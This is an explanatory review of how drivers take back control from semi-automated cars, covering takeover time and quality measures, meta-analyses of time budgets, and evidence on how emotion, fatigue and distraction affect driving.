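# Driver emotion and takeover readiness in semi-automated vehicles

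## What a takeover is and how it is measured

A takeover is a driver's return to manual control of a car that has been steering and controlling its own speed. The driver, who may have been reading, playing a game or watching a film, has to take over because the car has reached a situation that its system cannot handle. Researchers study takeovers mostly in driving simulators to learn how quickly and safely drivers respond. Newer work also examines whether angry, sad or cheerful drivers respond differently.

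*Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 32 students at the University of Michigan. Each student sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a monitor and watched film clips on a tablet beside the seat while the simulated car drove itself in the right-hand lane. The experimenters had told the students that they did not need to watch the road. In one run, a voice said "takeover" and an icon of red hands on a red steering wheel appeared when the car was four seconds from a construction zone. The student had to look up, identify the hazard and move into the left lane. In other runs the hazard was a cyclist, a police car on the shoulder or a swerving vehicle. The students crashed five times during the study.

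The voice and the icon together make up the takeover request, the car's signal that the driver must resume control. The four seconds are the time budget, the time between the request and the hazard. *ViE-Take* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a longer budget of about six seconds, with the request coming about 100 metres before an obstacle as the car travelled at 60 km/h.

### Who has to watch the road

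The car industry sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), under a standard from the engineering body SAE International. Takeover research concerns Levels 2 and 3, and what separates them is the driver's job. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed but the person behind the wheel is still driving. The SAE chart that the education campaign PAVE (2026) distributes requires that person to supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the chart's wording changes to "You are not driving when these automated driving features are engaged", with the proviso that the driver must drive when the feature requests it. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency, boils Level 2 down to "You drive, you monitor." SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related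 to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) puts the boundary in the same place: from Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task. (German studies often write "highly automated driving" for what SAE calls conditional automation.)

A Level 2 driver may have to take over at any time, perhaps with no warning, but should already be looking at the road. A Level 3 driver gets a request to take over but may be looking away from the road when it comes.

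That freedom causes the trouble. *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of its effects in a moving-base simulator at BMW. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the driver worked on a visual search task. A vehicle ahead then swerved aside, revealing a crash in the lane, and a tone sounded at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before impact. A comparison group drove the same road manually, with no tone. In the five-second version, drivers taking over from automation produced accelerations averaging 6.81 m/s², compared with 2.89 m/s² for those already driving manually. In the seven-second version, the averages were 5.67 and 1.78 m/s².

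Drivers who came out of automation with seven seconds' warning had more time left once they began to act than manual drivers with five seconds' warning, but they still handled the car more roughly. The extra time did not fully make up for not knowing what was on the road. However, the two manual groups had only eight and five drivers with usable data.

*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, reports more mixed results from 60 people aged 20 to 76. Drivers taking over from automation looked at the mirrors and speedometer up to five seconds later than manual drivers. Even those who had been monitoring the car, as at Level 2, were slower than manual drivers after only about five minutes of automation. Yet when a critical event immediately followed the takeover request, the automated groups braked no later than the manual group, and collisions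 and critical situations were about as common in manual driving. Drivers who have stopped monitoring can still brake, but they seem to lack knowledge of their surroundings, especially the traffic behind and alongside them.

### The steps of a takeover

The driver first has to notice the signal. Most experiments combine a sound with a picture because a driver absorbed in a tablet may miss an icon on the dashboard. Next the driver has to drop the non-driving task. This takes almost no effort when the task is watching a film on a stand, and Du and colleagues suggest that their drivers could respond quickly partly because they had nothing in their hands. Kuehn's drivers held a tablet, and the researchers attributed part of the delay to finding somewhere to put it.

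Then the driver looks up. Gold and colleagues split this into a "gaze reaction", when the eyes first leave the task, and a "road fixation", when they first land on the scene ahead. The driver puts their hands on the wheel and has to work out what is in the lane, how fast it is approaching, and whether the next lane is free, then choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. A careful driver also checks the side mirror and looks over the shoulder.

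These steps can overlap or happen out of order. Hands can reach the wheel while the driver is still working out what is happening, and some drivers act before they understand much of the situation. In Gold's experiment, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, whichever warning time they were given. The researchers had left the blind spot empty, but if a car had been there, some of those lane changes could have ended in collisions.

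### Where the clock stops

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first control action. Nearly all studies start timing at the request, but they stop at different points, and this choice can change the result severalfold. Kuehn and colleagues timed several reactions in the same takeovers. The table gives the time by which 90 percent of their most distracted drivers, who were playing Tetris, had made each reaction.

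| What the driver had done | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

All of these are defensible answers to "how long does a takeover take?" The choice matters to anyone deciding what range the sensors need, because a car at 120 km/h covers about 267 metres in eight seconds. The last row is worrying because it suggests that many drivers had switched off the automation before they first looked in a mirror.

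These times are also much longer than the averages in other experiments, partly because they describe the slower drivers. Gold's drivers, with the five-second warning, first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. Kuehn's car also kept steering and braking until the driver switched the automation off, and would stop on its own after ten seconds, which may have made people feel less hurried.

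The first steering or pedal input is a common end point, but it needs a threshold because drivers often move the wheel slightly by accident when they grab it. Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate once the wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake had travelled 10 percent of its range. Du and colleagues used the same values and accepted either pedal. Wang and colleagues measured the time until the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel, and called it reaction time. A button press is easy to record, but it shows only that the driver has accepted control, and drivers can forget to press it. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had to discard 16 of 513 takeovers because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button.

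Liang's team recorded all three end points (first look at the road, button press, first steering or pedal input) and tested whether situational awareness and spare capacity predicted each. Situational awareness is how well the driver perceives and understands the surroundings, and spare capacity is the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. Adding measures of awareness to a model that used only the driver's characteristics cut the typical prediction error by 9 to 10 percent for the look and the button press, while spare capacity gave no reliable improvement. For the first steering or pedal input, spare capacity cut the error by about 12 percent and awareness by about 6 percent. Timing may explain part of this difference, because the researchers measured spare capacity partly from eye movements made during the takeover itself. Still, the end points seem to reflect different mental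 work, so a result about button presses, including one about emotion, may not hold for steering.

### How good was it?

Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver handles the car after resuming control. Most studies compute it from the car's movements between the takeover request and the end of the manoeuvre.

Maximum resulting acceleration combines braking or speeding up (longitudinal acceleration) with sideways acceleration from steering:

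a_res = √(a_long² + a_lat²)

A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² has a resulting acceleration of √(9 + 16) = 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. The measure is the highest resulting acceleration during the manoeuvre, with braking and swerving taken at the same instant. The two are combined this way because the tyres can pass only a limited total force to the road. A driver who uses most of that force for braking has little left for steering, and near the limit the car becomes unstable.

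Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes:

jerk = change in acceleration ÷ time taken

If braking builds from 0 to 4 m/s² in half a second, the average jerk is 8 m/s³, which passengers feel as a lurch. If it builds over two seconds, the average jerk is 2 m/s³. Du and colleagues combined longitudinal and lateral jerk, as they did for acceleration, and took the maximum.

Time to collision is the time left before impact if speeds and paths stay as they are:

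time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

In Wang's set-up, the car is travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle 100 metres away at the takeover request, so the time to collision is six seconds. If the driver holds that speed and leaves the lane 4.5 seconds later, the gap has shrunk to 25 metres and the time to collision to 1.5 seconds (25 ÷ 16.7). This is the minimum time to collision for the takeover, and a lower value would mean the car came closer to crashing.

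The measures can disagree. A driver who brakes hard and early keeps a long time to collision but scores badly on acceleration and jerk. Du and colleagues offer roughly this explanation for finding no effect of emotion on time to collision. That result may also call for caution because they marked the minimum time to collision as "not applicable" when a driver crashed, which removes the worst takeovers from the average. They also complain that researchers use so many different quality measures that the findings are hard to combine.

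People can also rate the quality of a takeover. Wang and colleagues had four raters score each takeover on a five-level scale: complete loss of control (such as a collision), near miss, driving error, imprecise control, and perfect performance. Liang and colleagues asked drivers how risky the takeover had felt and how satisfied they were with it.

Takeover readiness is how prepared the driver is to resume control at a given moment. It differs from how well the driver takes over, because a ready driver can still do badly in difficult traffic. Wang and colleagues had each driver report "ready" or "not ready", and counted only complete unpreparedness as not ready. The drivers answered after the takeover, so someone who had just hit an obstacle might well conclude that they had not been ready. The label may therefore partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to help predict.

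Speed alone does not show how well a driver took over. In Gold's experiment, drivers given a five-second warning braked about a second sooner on average than those given seven seconds (2.06 against 3.10 seconds), but they performed worse. They relied more on the brake, checked mirrors and shoulders less, and in three cases stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. A hard stop in a motorway lane can also endanger the drivers behind. The difference in acceleration between the two groups, however, could easily have been due to chance. The shorter warning caused both the faster braking and the mistakes, so the experiment shows that a low takeover time can result from too little warning, not that naturally quick drivers take over badly.

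### Emotion, fatigue and distraction

Most takeover studies measure emotion on two axes, an approach that goes back to the psychologist James Russell in 1980. Valence is how unpleasant or pleasant the emotion is, and arousal is how subdued or excited it is. Anger is unpleasant and excited, sadness is unpleasant and subdued, lively happiness is pleasant and excited, and calm is pleasant and subdued.

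Drivers usually rate their own valence and arousal with the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of simple pictures of a human figure. One row runs from an unhappy figure to a happy one and the other from a drowsy figure to an agitated one, and the driver picks a point from 1 to 9 on each. Du and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from −1 to 1, so that 5 became zero. A valence of 7 and an arousal of 3 then become 0.5 and −0.5, which is calm. They deleted ratings of exactly zero because these are neither positive nor negative. Their drivers filled in the scale after the takeover and had to think back to the film, and the researchers concede that the takeover could have affected what they remembered.

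Rating emotions by valence and arousal makes them easy to compare but loses detail. Fear and anger both have negative valence and high arousal, yet there is no obvious reason why a frightened driver should steer like an angry one. Negative valence and low arousal can also describe different emotions. Du and colleagues used film scenes of a death to induce sadness, while Wang and colleagues used recorded lectures on mathematical analysis to induce mainly boredom. Both experiments report results for negative valence and low arousal, so a reader who compares only the labels would think they tested the same thing.

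Fatigue is not an emotion, but it overlaps with this scheme. A sleepy driver and a contented one may both mark low arousal, though only the sleepy one is struggling to stay awake. UDV's *Tiredness and level 3*, from the German insurers' accident research group, treats tiredness and long drives as conditions to test in their own right. Kuehn and colleagues mention early results suggesting that people in highly automated cars cannot stay alert to their surroundings for long with nothing to do, especially when short of sleep.

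Distraction concerns where the driver's attention is, regardless of mood. It is hard to separate from emotion, because a film that makes drivers sad also takes their eyes off the road. Showing a film in every condition helps, but some films hold attention more than others. Kuehn and colleagues found slight delays, mostly in the first steps of the takeover, when the task was more engaging and harder to interrupt. If an exciting clip slows the takeover, the cause may be its hold on the driver's attention rather than the excitement.

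### Scoring a prediction

Some researchers train models to predict takeover time, takeover quality or driver readiness from vehicle signals or video of the driver. They usually score these models by accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, but a useless model can still have high accuracy.

If the driver was ready in 80 of 100 takeovers, a program that always predicts "ready" is 80 percent accurate. The accuracy that comes from always predicting the most common class is called the majority guess, and a useful model has to beat it. In Wang's time categories, a reaction was "medium" if it lay within one standard deviation of the average, between 1.22 and 2.10 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve exactly, about 68 percent would be medium, and a program could reach that accuracy by always predicting "medium".

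The F1 score looks at one class at a time. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that were correct, recall is the share of true cases that it caught, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a real model flags 20 of the 100 drivers as not ready and is right about 12 of them, its precision and recall are both 12 out of 20, so its F1 for "not ready" is 0.6. The always-ready program catches nobody and gets 0. Their accuracies differ by only four points, 84 percent against 80, although only the model could ever warn anybody. Wang and colleagues report a weighted F1, which averages the classes' F1 scores, weighting each by the size of its class. The model's weighted F1 is 0.84 and the always-ready program's is 0.71, so a weighted F1 can be fairly high even when a program misses every driver who is not ready.

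A model's score also depends on whose takeovers it is tested on. Drivers differ in their faces, the way they sit and how hard they brake, so a model can learn to recognise a person and predict their behaviour from their earlier takeovers. A leave-one-driver-out test prevents this by scoring the model only on drivers whose data it never saw in training. With Wang's 21 drivers and 12 takeovers each, the model would be trained on 20 drivers and tested on the other driver's 12 takeovers, repeating until each driver had been left out once. Liang and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. Unless the split keeps each driver's takeovers together, the same drivers appear in both the training and test data. A set of 466 takeovers by 57 drivers has about eight per driver, from which the model could learn to recognise the driver instead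 of the driver's state.

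## What determines takeover time and quality: pooled studies

Average takeover times in published experiments range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest case had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants to find out what else affects takeover time. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators.

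This meta-analysis statistically combined the results of many studies. It treated each experimental condition, such as "older drivers, reading, seven seconds' warning", as one data point and weighted all 520 equally, whether a condition had 20 drivers or more than 100. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds across condition averages. Individual drivers vary more than this. The pooled times also have different end points, because some studies measured to a button press and others to the first steering or braking.

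Zhang and colleagues first compared conditions within studies where only one factor changed. On average, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to take over with a long time budget than with a short one, and 1.33 seconds longer when holding a device. They were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which matters because most experiments test each driver repeatedly. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Surrounding traffic added about half a second, though few studies tested it.

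Comparisons between studies can mislead. Conditions with an audible takeover request had a longer average takeover time than those without one (2.80 against 2.33 seconds). But when researchers compared an audible request with a purely visual one in the same experiment, the sound made drivers 1.41 seconds faster. Studies with audible requests more often simulated Level 3, where drivers tend to have more time and more distractions.

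Zhang and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that adjusts for several influences at once. Its baseline is a Level 3 car with an audible request, a visual task on a fixed screen, no other road users to consider and high urgency (usually eight seconds or less before a collision). The table shows how the modelled average changes when one of these conditions changes.

| Change from the baseline | Average takeover time |
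|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency (8–15 s budget) | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency (longer budget or no collision risk) | 3.43 s |

In this model, using a handheld device multiplies takeover time by 1.26 and the presence of other road users multiplies it by 1.20, so the two together raise it from 2.15 seconds to about 3.25 seconds.

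The handheld effect is largely physical, as it was for Kuehn's drivers with their tablets. Urgency works differently, because Zhang and colleagues argue that drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A long takeover time may therefore show that they saw no need to rush, and the researchers conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design target.

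The model still left a lot of variation unexplained. More than three quarters of it was between studies, which suggests that unrecorded differences between the laboratories' set-ups matter.

### The drivers an average hides

A time budget has to be long enough for the drivers who respond late. Most takeover times are short and close together, but a few drivers take far longer than the rest. Researchers also tend to leave drivers who never respond out of the average. If nine drivers respond after 2.5 seconds and the tenth hits the obstacle without reacting, the reported average is 2.5 seconds.

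Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives a rough indication of how long slower drivers take. It gives little indication of extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. For that reason, they say their analysis cannot be used to determine a safe time budget.

A car can travel much farther during a slow takeover than during a typical one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists an experiment by Melcher and colleagues in which the median driver took 3.5 seconds to take over and the slowest took 6.7. The table shows how far a car travels in that slowest time, and in the average time from the meta-analysis, at a steady 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and 130 km/h (36.1 m/s).

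| Takeover time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average across conditions) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 6.7 s (slowest driver in one experiment) | 112 m | 242 m |

These distances are for a car that holds its speed until the driver's first input. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 m/s², would add about 17 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 81 metres from 130 km/h. In ViE-Take, the warning came 100 metres before the obstacle at 60 km/h, so a driver who needed 6.7 seconds would have hit it before responding.

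### How much time is enough

Liang, Calvert and van Lint investigated what makes a time budget sufficient. They searched two databases for English-language work from 2010 to 2025, found 277 records and kept 100 articles, six of them earlier reviews. They compared and organised the findings but did not calculate new pooled effects.

Liang and colleagues found no single sufficient time budget for takeovers. The recommended budgets in the eleven experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. They attribute the disagreement to differences in drivers, scenarios and speeds, and to the lack of a common standard for a good takeover. One team judged 10 seconds acceptable because it wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, while another reported that elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

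Another, simpler reason may be the limited range of budgets tested. In eight of the eleven experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Comparing four and seven seconds can show that seven is better, but not whether ten would be better still. These recommendations are therefore better read as lower limits.

The review splits the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

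The buffer is the time left for braking or changing lanes once the driver has begun to act. Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover times from the recommended budgets and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, most of the recommended time budget comes after the driver begins to act, which is when studies stop measuring takeover time.

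Averages also hide how little time slow drivers have. Melcher's drivers had ten seconds, which left the median driver a buffer of 6.5 seconds and the slowest only 3.3. The review cites another experiment that compared buffers of three to six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' limit. The slowest driver's buffer was shorter than that, although the scenarios differ.

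The sum is also hard to use because takeover time depends on the budget. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues that the review includes, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second budget, then fell to 3.08 seconds with a fifteen-second budget. When the budget grew from three to eleven seconds, drivers took only 1.4 seconds longer on average to act, which left the other 6.6 seconds as buffer. Huang and Pitts found almost no difference in takeover time between budgets of four and seven seconds (1.75 and 1.79 seconds). A designer who measures takeover times under one budget therefore cannot assume that they will hold under another.

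Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome follows an upside-down U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time improves safety and comfort up to a peak, after which the outcome slowly gets worse because the takeover becomes inefficient and drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. The rising part of the curve has good support, including the rough handling Gold's team saw after short warnings. Support for the falling part is weaker. The decline depends largely on counting comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome, and the preference for 45 seconds suggests it may start late for some people. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative proposal and call for experiments to measure it. Since the peak would differ between drivers and situations, they favour having the car adapt the budget to both.

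### Measured quality and felt quality

Drivers' own opinions of a takeover may not match what the car recorded. Liang and colleagues collected both in a simulator study of 466 takeovers. Drivers travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway had seven seconds to avoid a crash ahead. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and drivers played a memory game at one of three difficulty levels before taking over. After each takeover, they rated risk and satisfaction and said how many seconds they would have liked to add or remove.

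Spare capacity (ability minus demands) helped predict both kinds of quality, but it improved predictions of the drivers' opinions much more. Adding it to a model that used only the driver's characteristics cut the typical prediction error by 37 percent for satisfaction and 26 percent for felt risk, compared with 10 to 14 percent for the sharpest steering, acceleration and braking. Drivers with less spare capacity handled the car more abruptly.

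Part of that gap may come from the questionnaire. Drivers rated both their ability and their satisfaction just after the takeover, and those who were pleased with how it went would probably rate both highly. The steering and braking data do not have this problem, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to how much spare capacity matters.

Adding spare capacity did not reliably improve predictions of the minimum time to collision or the driver's wish for more time. Driver characteristics such as age, distance driven and trust in automation predicted both about as well on their own. These two outcomes may reflect lasting habits, or the characteristics may simply have let the model identify individual drivers.

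Satisfied drivers also tended to spend less time looking at the side mirrors. Perhaps they had the situation under control and needed only a glance. Or they may have missed traffic that would have worried them, in which case their satisfaction is weak evidence of safety.

### Abilities that predict a collision

Drivers given the same warning in the same traffic can have very different outcomes. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested whether mental abilities explain why. They analysed 113 drivers aged 20 to 60, who each faced only one critical takeover so that nobody could improve with practice.

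The simulated car drove at 110 km/h while the driver read a scrolling text for about six minutes. The text stopped, and two seconds later the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the takeover request. Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision, mostly by slowing down or stopping and letting both cars pass. The other fifty crashed, usually into the first of the fast cars.

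The drivers also took nine tests of attention, coordination, memory and self-control. Together with age and driving experience, these gave 15 measures, and the researchers looked for the combination that best predicted who would crash. Spatial working memory had the largest weight. In this test, squares light up one after another on a grid, and the person repeats the sequence. Drivers who remembered two more squares had 56 percent higher odds of avoiding a collision, which would turn an even chance into about 61 percent. Good hand-eye coordination and high annual mileage also helped.

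Drivers who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping an action crashed more often. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers ignored the road so thoroughly while reading that they were slow to turn their attention back to it. The researchers did not track eye movements, so this explanation is a guess.

Their final model, which used five measures, classified 70.8 percent of drivers correctly, compared with 56 percent if every driver were assigned to the larger group. It identified 30 of the 50 drivers who crashed and wrongly flagged 13 of the 63 who did not. But the researchers chose it from 32,767 possible combinations of measures, using the same 113 drivers on whom they scored it. A model with all 15 measures was only 60 percent accurate. They tested the final model by shuffling the data 10,000 times, but used only the five measures already chosen and did not repeat the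 search. Accuracy on new drivers would probably be lower. The difference in memory scores between the two groups is also no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The study also left out five people because of technical problems or improper manoeuvres. These manoeuvres included losing control of the car and not responding to the takeover request, the failures a safety system would most need to predict.

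### Predicting an average and predicting a person

In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) trained a model on Zhang's collection of published averages. They dropped the 19.79-second condition as an outlier, which left 519 conditions. They used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

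The predictions differed from the published averages by 0.51 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for an ordinary linear regression. Urgency contributed most to the predictions, followed by the time budget, the average age of the group and whether drivers held a device. The error may be somewhat larger for new studies, because each study supplied about four conditions with much the same set-up, and the model may have picked up patterns specific to individual studies, as other models can with individual drivers.

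Even a perfect version of this model would give every driver in a condition the same time. The differences between those drivers, which the averaging removes, would all remain as error. In the conditions that Liang's review tabulates from three experiments, the standard deviation between drivers averages about 1.2 seconds. The model's own typical error, with large misses weighted more heavily, is about 0.8 seconds. If the two are independent, the typical error for one driver is

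√(0.8² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.4 seconds

or about 52 metres at 130 km/h.

Ayoub and colleagues found that predicted takeover time rises with age up to about 45 and then falls. However, their age data are group averages, and a group averaging 45 could consist of people aged 25 and 65. The pattern is therefore little evidence of how quickly a particular 45-year-old will take over, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear age effect within studies. Ayoub and colleagues accept that collisions depend on individual takeover times, and offer their model as a baseline to which others could add data about the driver.

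### Where emotion comes in

This pooled research has barely covered emotion. Of the 18 variables that Zhang and colleagues coded, six describe the non-driving task, four the takeover request, and three the time budget or urgency. One records whether the driver had to consider other road users. Age is the only variable about the driver as a person. The researchers could code only what the original papers reported, and they left out drowsiness because so many papers did not mention it.

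Ayoub and colleagues used the same 18 variables. They name emotional valence as one of the influences missing from their model, but they also cite experiments in which valence and arousal did not affect takeover time.

Liang's review covers more of the driver's state. It identifies 23 influences on takeover time and discusses arousal alongside fatigue and drowsiness, but it uses "arousal" to mean general alertness, with or without emotion. It cites Du's film-clip experiment only as one of many sources for the list. In the study of 466 takeovers, drivers described how angry or anxious their takeover style was, and both answers helped predict some of the results. However, the drivers were describing a general tendency and answered only once, after the last takeover, so their answers do not show how they felt when a takeover request came.

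The meta-analysis estimates the effect on takeover time of holding a device (1.33 seconds) and of surrounding traffic (0.49 seconds). Neither it nor the later review estimates the effect of anger, sadness or boredom.

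## What theory and studies of manual driving suggest about emotion

Psychologists have studied emotion far more in manual driving than in takeovers. Their work suggests several ways a driver's mood could affect a takeover, but takeovers differ from manual driving in ways that could weaken or strengthen each effect.

### Visible emotion and crashes

*Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) used recordings from an American project that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars for up to two years. The project covered 3,542 drivers and about 32 million miles. The study compared 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with 19,732 short clips of uneventful driving, chosen at random with more from people who drove more.

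Analysts looked at 20 seconds of video from just before each crash, as NEJM Journal Watch describes, for signs of drink or drugs, fatigue, or strong emotion. "Emotion" covered visible anger, sadness, crying and agitation. The comparison was with "model driving", meaning that the driver was alert, attentive and sober:

odds ratio = (crashes with visible emotion ÷ crashes with model driving) ÷ (ordinary clips with visible emotion ÷ ordinary clips with model driving)

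Because crashes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two crash risks. The odds ratio for visible emotion was 9.8. For handheld phone use it was nearly four, according to the study's co-author Hankey (2016) in *Distractions and emotions*.

Such states were very rare. Drivers were visibly emotional in 0.22 percent of the ordinary clips, which is about 43 clips, or eight seconds per hour of driving. Working back from the odds ratio, visible emotion can have preceded at most about 19 of the 905 crashes, or 2 percent. Counts this small leave a lot of uncertainty. With 43 clips and 19 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval stretches by a factor of

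e^(1.96 × √(1/43 + 1/19)) ≈ 1.7

in each direction, from about 6 to 17. If there were fewer than 19 such crashes, it would be wider still.

The choice of comparison also raises the ratio. Dingus, in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, says that odds ratios are higher when measured against model driving. An emotional driver would look less dangerous compared with ordinary drivers, some of whom are tired or using their phones.

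Even a precise odds ratio would not show that emotion caused the crashes. A quarrel with a passenger could upset a driver and also take their eyes off the road. Twenty seconds is also long enough for the emotion to be a reaction to the danger that led to the crash, as when a reckless driver nearby makes someone angry and then hits them. Some of the angry drivers were probably speeding, which has a high odds ratio of its own.

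In *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, Young shows how much this kind of overlap can matter by reanalysing the speeding result with a later version of the same database. Many of the speeding drivers had also been making other errors, while the drivers in the comparison group had made none. Removing the cases with extra errors cut the odds ratios for speeding by about 30 percent. The original category had also apparently combined two very different behaviours. After all of Young's corrections, which included removing drivers who were doing something else at the wheel, the odds ratio was 5.4 for exceeding the speed limit and 71.5 for driving too fast for the conditions. Young did not reanalyse emotion, but that category also combines different states, and a sobbing driver may crash for different reasons than a furious one. Neither study matched its crashes and clips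 of ordinary driving by time of day, closeness to a junction or type of driver.

A model that leaves out emotion can produce a ratio of similar size. Han and Guo (2024), in *Risk Factors Re-evaluation with Bayesian Network Using SHRP 2 Data*, modelled several factors jointly with data from the same project. A safety-critical event was 9.69 times as likely when a driver made an error of judgement in heavy traffic, at a junction with traffic controls and on a slope, as when all five factors were at their safe level. If drivers tend to lose their temper in heavy traffic, some of the risk that Dingus's team linked to emotion may be due to the traffic.

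### Attention caught by the emotion

Emotion could affect a takeover by occupying the driver's mind. Du and colleagues note that people pay more attention to things and thoughts that fit their mood, and *Driver's emotional state and detection of vulnerable road users* (2023) cites research suggesting that negative emotions tend to prompt thoughts unrelated to driving. A driver who has just watched a death scene in a film may still be thinking about it after looking up. Takeover time should therefore increase slightly, because turning away from the film is harder. Takeover quality should suffer more, because the driver can grab the wheel promptly and still fail to notice a car in the next lane.

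Chan and Singhal (2013) had drivers pass roadside billboards showing pleasant, unpleasant and neutral words. Afterwards, the drivers remembered more of the unpleasant words than the pleasant ones. This suggests that unpleasant material takes more attention from the road, though a memory test is an indirect way to measure this.

In *Are happy drivers safer drivers?*, Zimasa, Jamson and Henson put people into a sad, neutral or happy mood, then showed them videos of traffic hazards while tracking their eyes and measuring their responses. The sad group responded most slowly and kept their eyes fixed longest on each point. The effects of happiness were less clear. Participants did not steer or brake, so the experiment bears on how quickly people notice a hazard, not on how they handle the car.

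Anger may draw a driver's attention to whatever caused it. In an experiment Techer describes in *Focused on the source of anger*, angry drivers had trouble keeping track of pedestrians who went out of sight behind another vehicle. They reacted to these pedestrians later than the other drivers did, but avoided collisions equally well. If the same is true of takeovers, anger could lengthen takeover time without causing more crashes.

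### Narrower and wider attention

The broaden-and-build theory, which the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson developed, concerns how much a person takes in. It holds that positive emotions broaden attention and bring more possible actions to mind, while negative emotions narrow both. (The "build" part is about the lasting skills and relationships that people gain from this over time, which matters little in a takeover that lasts seconds.)

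Du and colleagues used the theory to predict how emotion affects takeovers. A cheerful driver should take in the whole scene, including the traffic behind, and consider changing lanes as well as braking, while a frightened or angry driver should fix on the obstacle and brake hard. Takeover quality should therefore be better when valence is positive. It is unclear from the theory how valence should affect takeover time, since considering more options could delay the first action. Broad attention might also be a disadvantage if it takes in irrelevant things.

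Several manual-driving experiments fit the prediction. Hancock, Hancock and Janelle (2012) showed people emotional pictures while they drove, and the pleasant ones led to better lane control and lower speeds than the unpleasant ones. Du and colleagues also cite work by Trick's team and by Groeger that links positive valence with better control of the car.

Pêcher, Lemercier and Cellier (2009) found the opposite with music. Drivers slowed down a lot when they heard happy music and kept their lane less well than with sad music. Du and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the experiments induced emotion in different ways, or because the drivers differed in their usual mood and experience. Happy music may also be more absorbing than sad music. If so, pleasant material can capture attention too, and an enjoyable film might prepare drivers for a takeover less well than a dull one.

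The drop in speed is also ambiguous. Drivers slowed down in both experiments, but control improved in Hancock's and worsened in Pêcher's. A driver may slow down out of caution or because their mind has wandered from the speedometer, and average speed alone does not show which.

### Arousal and speed of response

An excited driver may react faster. Trick, Brandigampola and Enns (2012) tested this in a simulator study, *How fleeting emotions affect hazard perception and steering while driving*. Drivers followed another car while pictures appeared on a display inside their own. They pressed a button to classify each picture as positive or negative, which ensured that they looked at it. Occasionally the car in front slowed suddenly and they had to brake. The pictures varied in arousal as well as valence, so the researchers could separate their effects.

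According to Du and colleagues' summary, drivers responded faster to hazards after seeing more arousing pictures, but only when the hazard came shortly after the picture. They also cite two music experiments, by Ünal's team in 2013 and Navarro's in 2018. In a car-following task, drivers responded better to changes in the leading car's speed with arousing music than with relaxing music.

The simplest prediction is that drivers take over faster when arousal is high. The effect on takeover quality is less certain. Alertness could help drivers judge the situation, or they could act before looking properly, as many of Gold's drivers did when they had only five seconds.

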